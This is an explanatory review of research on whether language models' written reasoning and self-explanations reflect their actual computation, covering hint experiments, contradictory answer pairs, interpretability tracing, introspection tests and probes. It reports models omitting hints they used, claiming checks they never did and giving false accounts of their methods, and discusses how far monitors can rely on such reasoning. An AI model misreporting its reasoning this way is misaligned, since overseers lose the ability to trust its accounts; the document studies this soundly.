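| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods give different results for the professor hint. A phrase search credits any reasoning that mentions what the professor believes, even if the reasoning then presents the answer as worked out independently. Claude instead judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Depending on the standard, the models acknowledged the professor either almost always or about half the time.

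Two further differences probably helped raise Young's rate. Some of Anthropic's hints were correct, and a model that follows a correct hint can also give a sound argument for the answer, which makes the hint easier to leave out. Young's main rate also excludes a visual hint that reordered the options instead of adding words. Models can easily follow a pattern like that without describing it.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough count of key phrases, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress what they have recognised. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer may not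 explain anything.

As models improve, their written reasoning could also become a less complete record, because they can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

### Misleading reasoning without a planted hint

Most questions don't contain a planted hint such as a professor's opinion, so the hint experiments can't show how often a chain of thought misleads in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and its two explanations can't both be sound.

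Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

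The researchers counted a pair of questions only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of 4,834 pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

Claude's 0.04% is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the same model left out 75% of the hints it used, because the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had influenced, so its rate measures how often an account omits a known influence. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all their pairs, including the many that the model handled without trouble. Their rate measures how often one particular kind of influence shows up, and it misses any influence that does not produce a contradiction.

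Some of the contradictions may come from faulty memory. In many pairs, the model cited different facts each time, such as two release dates for one film, and the wording of the question might have affected which date it recalled. In 18% of a typical model's contradictory pairs, though, the argument changed without any such change in the facts, and faulty memory can't explain those.

In each of these pairs at least one answer is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad reasoning behind right answers, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students. One problem asks for which $n$ there are positive whole numbers satisfying

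$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning off, found a solution for $n=1$. For $n=2$ it tried a single set of numbers, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every larger $n$. The final answer, that only $n=1$ works, is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model marked the step as invalid.

These shortcuts are too regular to be random slips. When the researchers ran the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% overall. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers. The proof is bad whatever happened inside the model, so a reader can find the fault by checking the steps. But the reader can't tell from the text whether Claude guessed the result, remembered it, or had better grounds than it wrote down.

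### Hints that work through the reasoning

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who use hint experiments confuse an incomplete account with a false one. They point out that any explanation in words has to compress a huge computation and will leave things out.

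To test whether the hint works through the written reasoning, they mixed and matched. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. The hint's direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

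$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The first adds the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it. The second removes the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote with it. If that reasoning did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning written after it made the hinted answer more likely, even though that reasoning didn't mention the professor. This held for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

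A positive indirect effect shows that the text carries some of the hint's influence, but not that the text explains why the model came to favour the answer. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer would also make that answer more probable, even if the model wrote the argument only because of the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a method of restarting a model from different points in its reasoning, which is meant to locate this influence. The hint might change how the model frames the question at the start, how it weighs the evidence at the end, or every step slightly.

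Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in $k$ would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at $k=16$, which they take as a sign that single transcripts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each attempt mentions the hint with probability $q$, the chance of at least one mention is

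$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.134$, this is 90% at $k=16$, so a model that stays silent in 87% of its transcripts would produce the same result.

They reply that random mentions would make the chance rise for every kind of hint, but it hardly rose for metadata or for black squares marking the answer. The chance would also hardly rise if $q$ were very low. If a model mentions the squares once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%.

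The counts of mentions are also unreliable. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on transcripts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### What a missing mention can prove

If a hint changed a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the account is incomplete, and someone who relied on it would not learn why the model chose that answer. Researchers can only conclude this if they show that the hint changed the answer. Young compared one answer without the hint to one with it, but a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes give the hinted one by chance. In some of the apparent omissions, the hint may therefore have had no effect.

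Written steps can contribute to an answer even when they omit something that influenced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this contribution separately by cutting a chain of thought short after each sentence and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stops changing early, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The reasons it gives afterwards could still be the true ones.

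An omission also doesn't prove that the model was hiding something. Anthropic writes that reasoning models often hide their true thought processes, but a model may instead fail to mention an influence because its training never taught it to report one. The experiments would produce the same results in both cases.

For someone monitoring a model, the practical question is how reassuring a transcript is when it mentions no shortcut. Suppose the model uses a shortcut in a share $b$ of cases and mentions it in a share $m$ of those, and never mentions a shortcut it didn't use. When the transcript is silent, the probability that the model used one anyway is

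$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{silent}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)}$$

The next table starts from even odds, $b = 0.5$, and uses the mention rates above.

| Source of the mention rate | Mention rate | Chance of a shortcut in a silent transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Models rewarded for following wrong hints | 2% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic | 39% | 38% |
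| DeepSeek-R1, Young, Claude as judge | 74.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Young, phrase search and panel | 94.8% | 5% |

At the lowest rate, a transcript without a mention gives a monitor almost no reassurance, and the monitor's confidence would depend heavily on which of the two judges of R1's transcripts it relied on. A mention is far more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. If a model writes that it took its answer from a leaked key, a monitor can reject the answer without knowing how complete the rest of the account is.

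## Comparing a model's account of its method with the computation inside it

Hint experiments can only test whether a model mentions a cause that researchers planted. To check a model's account of a method it found for itself, researchers have to compare that account with the model's activations.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

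The researchers found a different method in the model's activations for 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, taking a number near 36 and a number near 60 and producing a sum near 92. Another path determines the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths run in parallel and then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

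Claude's account is partly right, because Claude did use a remembered fact about 6 and 9. But the researchers found no carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the 1 carried from the ones column, whereas Claude estimated the whole sum separately.

Claude's answer correctly describes how to add, but it is an unfaithful account of what Claude did. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote but has to develop its own way of doing them inside the network. That is plausible, though Claude may also have taken "how did you get that?" as a request for a method that a person could check.

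### How the researchers traced the method

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique. A single unit in a language model usually contributes to many unrelated functions, so examining units one at a time reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a *replacement model* that uses up to 30 million new units, called *features*, to imitate part of Claude's network. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

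To see what each feature does in addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when it was active. They then calculated how much the features in one sum contributed to each other. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

and the contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. Following the largest contributions gives a map of the paths from "36" and "59" to "95".

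The map describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by reversing features in Claude itself. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they reversed those for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

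Neither wrong answer rules out carrying, since someone who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by the school method. The better evidence against it is that interfering with the last digit left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and interfering with the estimate did not change the last digit. If Claude had carried the 1, the tens digit should have depended on the ones column.

The technique also misses a lot. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to move information between tokens. The researchers took these movements as given, so their map shows what information arrived but not why the model moved it. The map also contains uninterpretable correction terms that make up for the replacement model's errors. Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. The two parallel paths are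 well supported, but these limitations make it less certain that the model doesn't carry.

A model's account of its method sometimes matches the computation inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude's written steps matched its activations, which included features for the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

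### Patterns a model could put into words

If Claude's estimate of 92 never reaches the part of the network that produces explanations, Claude cannot report it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) offers a way to look for the boundary between what a model can report and what it can't. Gurnee and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activation patterns that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

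Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$. A tiny change to them alters the final layer's activations at that position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

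Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ estimates their usual effect on the final layer. The model's own last step, a matrix $W_U$, then gives every token a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output, now or later.

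Averaging over many different texts separates what a pattern means from how the model uses it in one prompt. For example, a pattern for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely in a question about legs, but on average it should mostly make the word "spider" more likely.

The lens often shows words that appear nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine", then "seven" in later layers. The researchers call these patterns together the *J-space*, which accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity.

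They compare it to the *global workspace* in a theory about the brain. In this theory, most mental processing is unconscious and specialised, and people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared channel that many other processes can read.

### Swapping Spanish for French

To find out what Claude uses these patterns for, the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish. They measured the strength of the patterns for "Spanish" and "French", swapped the two strengths, and changed nothing else. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache add two examples to Anthropic's.

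| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The swap shows that the "Spanish" pattern affects Claude's answer, since changing the pattern changed the language Claude named. Finding the pattern in the lens would not have been enough to show this, because it might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. The swap also shows that Claude did not need the pattern to keep writing Spanish. Naming a language and writing in it can therefore draw on at least partly different representations.

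This is a single dissociation, so continuing the passage may just be harder to disrupt than naming its language, because every Spanish word already on the page is a cue to write another. A change that made Claude continue in French while still naming the language as Spanish would be stronger evidence of separate representations. Claude also misnamed the language only because researchers had interfered with it, so the experiment shows how such a mismatch could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

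Claude uses the J-space for reasoning as well as talking. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8. In tasks like this, the same pattern can both contribute to the answer and be available for the model to report. Flexible reasoning depends on the J-space more than well-practised skills do, so a model's account of its method is likely to be least reliable for those skills, which may include adding two small numbers.

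At the suggestion of Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues ran another experiment in which Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from some of the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude failed about five times as often when it had to name a different country.

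Anthropic invited commentary from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They call the work a landmark but have several reservations. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and they think the researchers have not fully demonstrated this in Claude. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although later analyses reduced this to about six coherent ideas. Claude also has no dedicated workspace units, no activity that sustains itself in loops, no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

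These reservations are mostly about whether Claude resembles a conscious brain, and the result of the language swap doesn't depend on that. Their comment on the addition case is more relevant. They compare Claude's false account to the stories people invent about their own mental processes, and suggest that the J-space has similar blind spots, though they add that nobody has documented this well enough.

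The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an approximate and incomplete picture of what Claude can report. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Noticing an injected concept

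If a model can report some of its internal states, it should sometimes be able to notice when they change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also led the addition study, sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before saying so. Claude's account of how it adds fails the first condition because it is inaccurate.

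Lindsey tested whether models could notice a concept injected into their activations. To get a pattern for "all capitals", for instance, he subtracted a model's activations on a control text from its activations on text in capitals. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

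Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 also reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. These results are good evidence for the first three conditions, but the evidence for the last is indirect. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up further details, such as how intense the thought felt.

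Another of his experiments is closer to having a model explain an action. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, so someone who altered them could make it claim an intention it never had.

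*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with large open models. The models detected that something unusual had happened but often could not identify what, and tended to name common, concrete concepts instead. A model's report that something is wrong may therefore be more reliable than its explanation of what is wrong.

Anthropic later reported more success at naming injected concepts. When researchers injected the J-space pattern for "lightning", Claude reported a thought about lightning, and the same held for many other concepts. But the lens picks out these patterns because they make a model more likely to say a certain word, so the injection could have pushed Claude towards "lightning" without Claude recognising anything about its own state. Lindsey's last condition is meant to exclude this possibility.

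In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect injected concepts, raising its accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. Low scores in untrained models are therefore not a fixed limit. Still, detecting one injected concept is much simpler than describing a method with several interacting steps.

### Training a model to explain itself

Developers could also train models to give accurate explanations, but a model might just memorise what a good explanation looks like. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to tell whether a model has done this. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. They could check its reply by removing the hint and asking again.

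The model was trained on correct explanations of its original behaviour, while a second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the explanations no longer described it correctly. A model that had only memorised the explanations would keep describing its old behaviour.

Instead, its explanations mostly matched the new behaviour. The next table covers only the cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations.

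| What the model had to predict | Explanations that matched its new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Whether a hint changes its answer to an exam question | 79% |
| Whether its moral judgement depends on a story being in the first person | 82% |
| Whether a user's stated role changes its decision to refuse | 63% |

The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues left out the part of the training that limited drift. It persisted when they used explanations of the behaviour of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, even though these were right for the original Qwen only 53% of the time. In another test, they taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. The model predicted the effect of removing a hint from the questions with 90.5% accuracy.

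This kind of training could make models better at reporting which parts of a prompt influence them, information they often leave out in hint experiments. But the explanations predict only what the model would answer, not how it would reach that answer. The model could make such a prediction by answering the question again without the hint, so Guo and colleagues don't claim that it has full access to its own computations. They also trained and tested each model on only one kind of task.

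Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that a general aim of training should be to make a model's descriptions of itself consistent with its behaviour. That would catch a model that denies following hints it does follow. It would probably not catch the false account of 36 + 59, because carrying the 1 and combining two estimates give the same answer.

### Does the explanation ever touch the cause?

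In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that asking a model for an explanation just starts another run. If the model can't access information about how it produced the first answer, its explanation can't reflect that process. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the model having no access to its earlier computation. Attention lets a model draw on stored activations from earlier in a conversation, and the "bread" experiment suggests that it sometimes does. So an explanation can depend on the earlier computation, though any particular explanation may not.

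*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for comparing a model's account of its method with the computation inside it. Eftekharizadeh began multiple-choice prompts with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

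A hint can shape a text without appearing in it, as the professor's opinion did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, so reading more explanations would not reveal whether the expert's opinion influenced them. Researchers have to examine the computation inside the model, and Eftekharizadeh argues that three common kinds of internal evidence are not enough without a matching control.

| Evidence that the explanation used the cue | Another possible reason | Control |
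|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any text | Test equally important components in the same layers |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a run with a different cue |
| A pattern in the activations reveals which option the expert chose | The information is present but unused | Build a pattern the same way from shuffled labels |

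In each case, what counts is how far the real intervention $I_C$ exceeds its control $I_0$:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the explanation, or in the probabilities of its next token.

In his strongest result, from one model, a pattern that revealed the expert's choice very accurately also had a large effect on the explanation, clearly larger than that of a random pattern of similar shape. But a pattern built from shuffled labels, which had nothing to do with the expert's actual choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Without this shuffled-label control, most researchers would probably have accepted the result as evidence that the explanation used the cue.

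None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. The fourth model passed one test, but the real intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts. Changing the expert's choice in that test also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model might have been responding to the agreement rather than the choice itself.

Guo and colleagues' evidence from inside their model looks less conclusive by this standard. They copied activations from one prompt to another and found that the places where this shifted the answer were largely the places where it shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some places in a network affect almost everything it writes, and that alone could produce a high correlation. But the correlation was only 0.527 in the model trained without the limit on drift, so such places probably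 don't fully account for the result.

The workspace swaps are stronger evidence because the output depended on which word the researchers put in. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital and the yuan as the currency, which an arbitrary change of the same size would be unlikely to produce. But those answers were about a country, not about Claude's reasons for doing something. A comparable test for the addition case would change how Claude reaches 95 without changing the answer, and check whether its account changes too.

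Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control to support only the verdict "not established", because the cue could have reached the explanation by a route that the experiment did not test. His results therefore do not prove Sarkar's claim that language models cannot explain themselves, but they raise the standard of evidence for claiming that a particular explanation came from the computation it describes.

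## Knowledge that can be read inside the model but does not reach its output

A model can contain information that appears in neither its answer nor its explanation. Researchers look for such information with probes, like the ones that detected when a model needed a calculator. A successful probe alone is not enough evidence to conclude that the model knew something and failed to say it or act on it.

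### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers medical emergencies. They collect patient messages that doctors have labelled hazardous or safe, run each one through the model, and save the activations from one layer. A linear probe turns a message's activations $\mathbf{a}$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat y = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$, so that hazardous messages score high and safe ones score low.

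The researchers then test the probe on messages they left out of its training. This step is essential because the probe's success on the training messages means very little. A layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, produces 3,584 numbers per token, so with only 400 messages, a linear probe could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones.

The usual test score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one:

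$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat y_{\text{hazardous}} > \hat y_{\text{safe}})$$

Suppose three hazardous messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The hazardous message scores higher in five of the six hazardous-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC measures only the ordering, so the share of hazards caught still depends on the cut-off someone chooses for raising an alarm.

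### Eliciting latent knowledge

This kind of probe requires people who already know the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem of finding out what a model knows when people don't have those answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. But a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the misleading video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report what it represents.

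The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a part added to the network that uses the AI's predictions to answer questions, on easy cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* translates the AI's predictions into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers on the easy cases, but when the video wrongly shows the diamond in place, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

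This argument shows that the training data cannot distinguish between the two reporters, but not which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough for them to reject the approach.

### A probe without human labels

One early attempt to avoid human labels was *contrast-consistent search*, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe $p$ to give each statement a probability of being true, using only the requirement that the two probabilities make sense together. For each pair, training minimises

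$$\big(p(x^+) - [1 - p(x^-)]\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow a useless probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the minimum gives that probe a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for one that gives 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers also adjusted the activations so that the probe couldn't just detect whether a statement ended in "yes" or "no".

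Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers. This was an early sign that a model's activations can hold a better answer than its output.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) described a serious weakness in the loss function, which does not favor truth over any other property that the probe can read. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that sets $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero. When the researchers added one of two random words to the end of each prompt, the probe often sorted the prompts by that word instead of by the right answer.

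What a person would believe is also such a property, so the method can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, even though it avoids human labels.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the reply misses

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend what to do. A doctor wrote half of the messages, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians labelled 144 of the 400 messages as hazardous.

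Qwen's replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), but a probe on one of its later layers separated hazardous from safe messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, whereas the AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs. Even a probe with an AUROC of 98.2% would catch only 45% of hazards if someone set its cut-off high enough.

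The published counts allow a fairer comparison. Qwen's replies were right on 281 of the 400 messages. Because a yes-or-no answer has only one cut-off, its AUROC is the average of the shares of hazardous messages (45.1%) and safe messages (84.4%) that Qwen classified correctly. The last column of the next table shows results for a simple rule that labels every doctor-written message hazardous and every real one safe.

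| | Probe | Qwen's replies | Source of the message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 70% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The probe still does much better than the replies. But the simple rule also does better than the replies, because 66% of the doctor-written messages were hazards, compared with only 6% of the real ones. The probe may therefore have done well partly by detecting who wrote each message. Basu and colleagues don't report its results separately for doctor-written and real messages.

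The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, where activations averaged over a whole message probably contain little more than which words are in it. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from detecting words common in emergencies rather than any assessment Qwen had made.

The figure for the replies is also too low, because the program that scored them searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". The prompt described Qwen's user as a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote that someone should contact the patient's provider, and the program counted this as a miss. When scored by a less strict program, Qwen caught 72.9% of the hazards and missed 39.

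### Trying to correct the output from inside

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by altering activations. They also tested a second model, Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 named, built-in medical concepts that users can turn up or down.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
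| Random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-related features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Caught minus missed" pattern, layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Caught minus missed" pattern, layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The best of those results came from turning the hazard concepts off, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. In Qwen, the most successful method was to subtract the average activations for hazards the model had missed from the average for those it had caught, then add a large multiple of the difference while the model wrote. This would raise the share of hazards caught from 45% to 56%. The published counts cover only the hazards, so they don't show how many safe messages the model would wrongly flag.

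The evidence from Basu and colleagues is too weak to support their suggestion that steering a model through its activations may have fundamental limits. They trained the feature dictionary on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once, so it hardly separated the model's activity into distinct parts. The program that read the replies also wrongly counted some detected hazards as missed. If the less strict count included the original 65 detections, Qwen had flagged 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards in other words. The "caught minus missed" pattern would then partly reflect a difference in phrasing.

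Correction can work when researchers know what is blocking the answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the prompt suggested that the user wanted to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that single feature raised accuracy to 93%. They present this as an informal early result, but Claude's perfect score without the harmful framing shows that it could answer the questions, whereas nobody showed that Qwen could recognise the hazards it missed in the clinical study.

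A hospital could also leave the model unchanged and use the probe as a separate alarm, as Basu and colleagues propose. The hospital would have to account for how rare hazards are. If 6% of messages were hazardous, and the probe caught 95% of the hazards and cleared 95% of the safe messages, about 45% of its alarms would be false.

### Wrong numbers that nobody mentions

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026; a different Goel led the study of Claude) had more control over their material because they generated it. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted errors in the earlier steps. For example, they might tell the model that 12 boxes at $5 each cost $61, then ask it to take 10% off. They compared each corrupted problem with a clean version and tested four small models from the Qwen and Llama families, one of them both with and without reasoning.

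A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Signals from the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, reached 0.57 to 0.69 at best. The models run without reasoning each gave 258 responses and never expressed doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always gave an extreme one, and high scores went with wrong answers about as often as low scores did.

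But the probe couldn't predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC among the corrupted problems was 0.47 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. Goel and colleagues present the contrast between this result and the 0.98 as their main finding.

The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the probe was trained to detect corruption and every problem in this second comparison was corrupted. An ideal detector would give them all the same high score and so couldn't rank them. A better test would be to train a new probe to predict failure. The sample was also small. The published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of these even without a planted error. Each model therefore had at most about 27 correct answers that an error could spoil, so each of these AUROCs could easily be off by 0.1.

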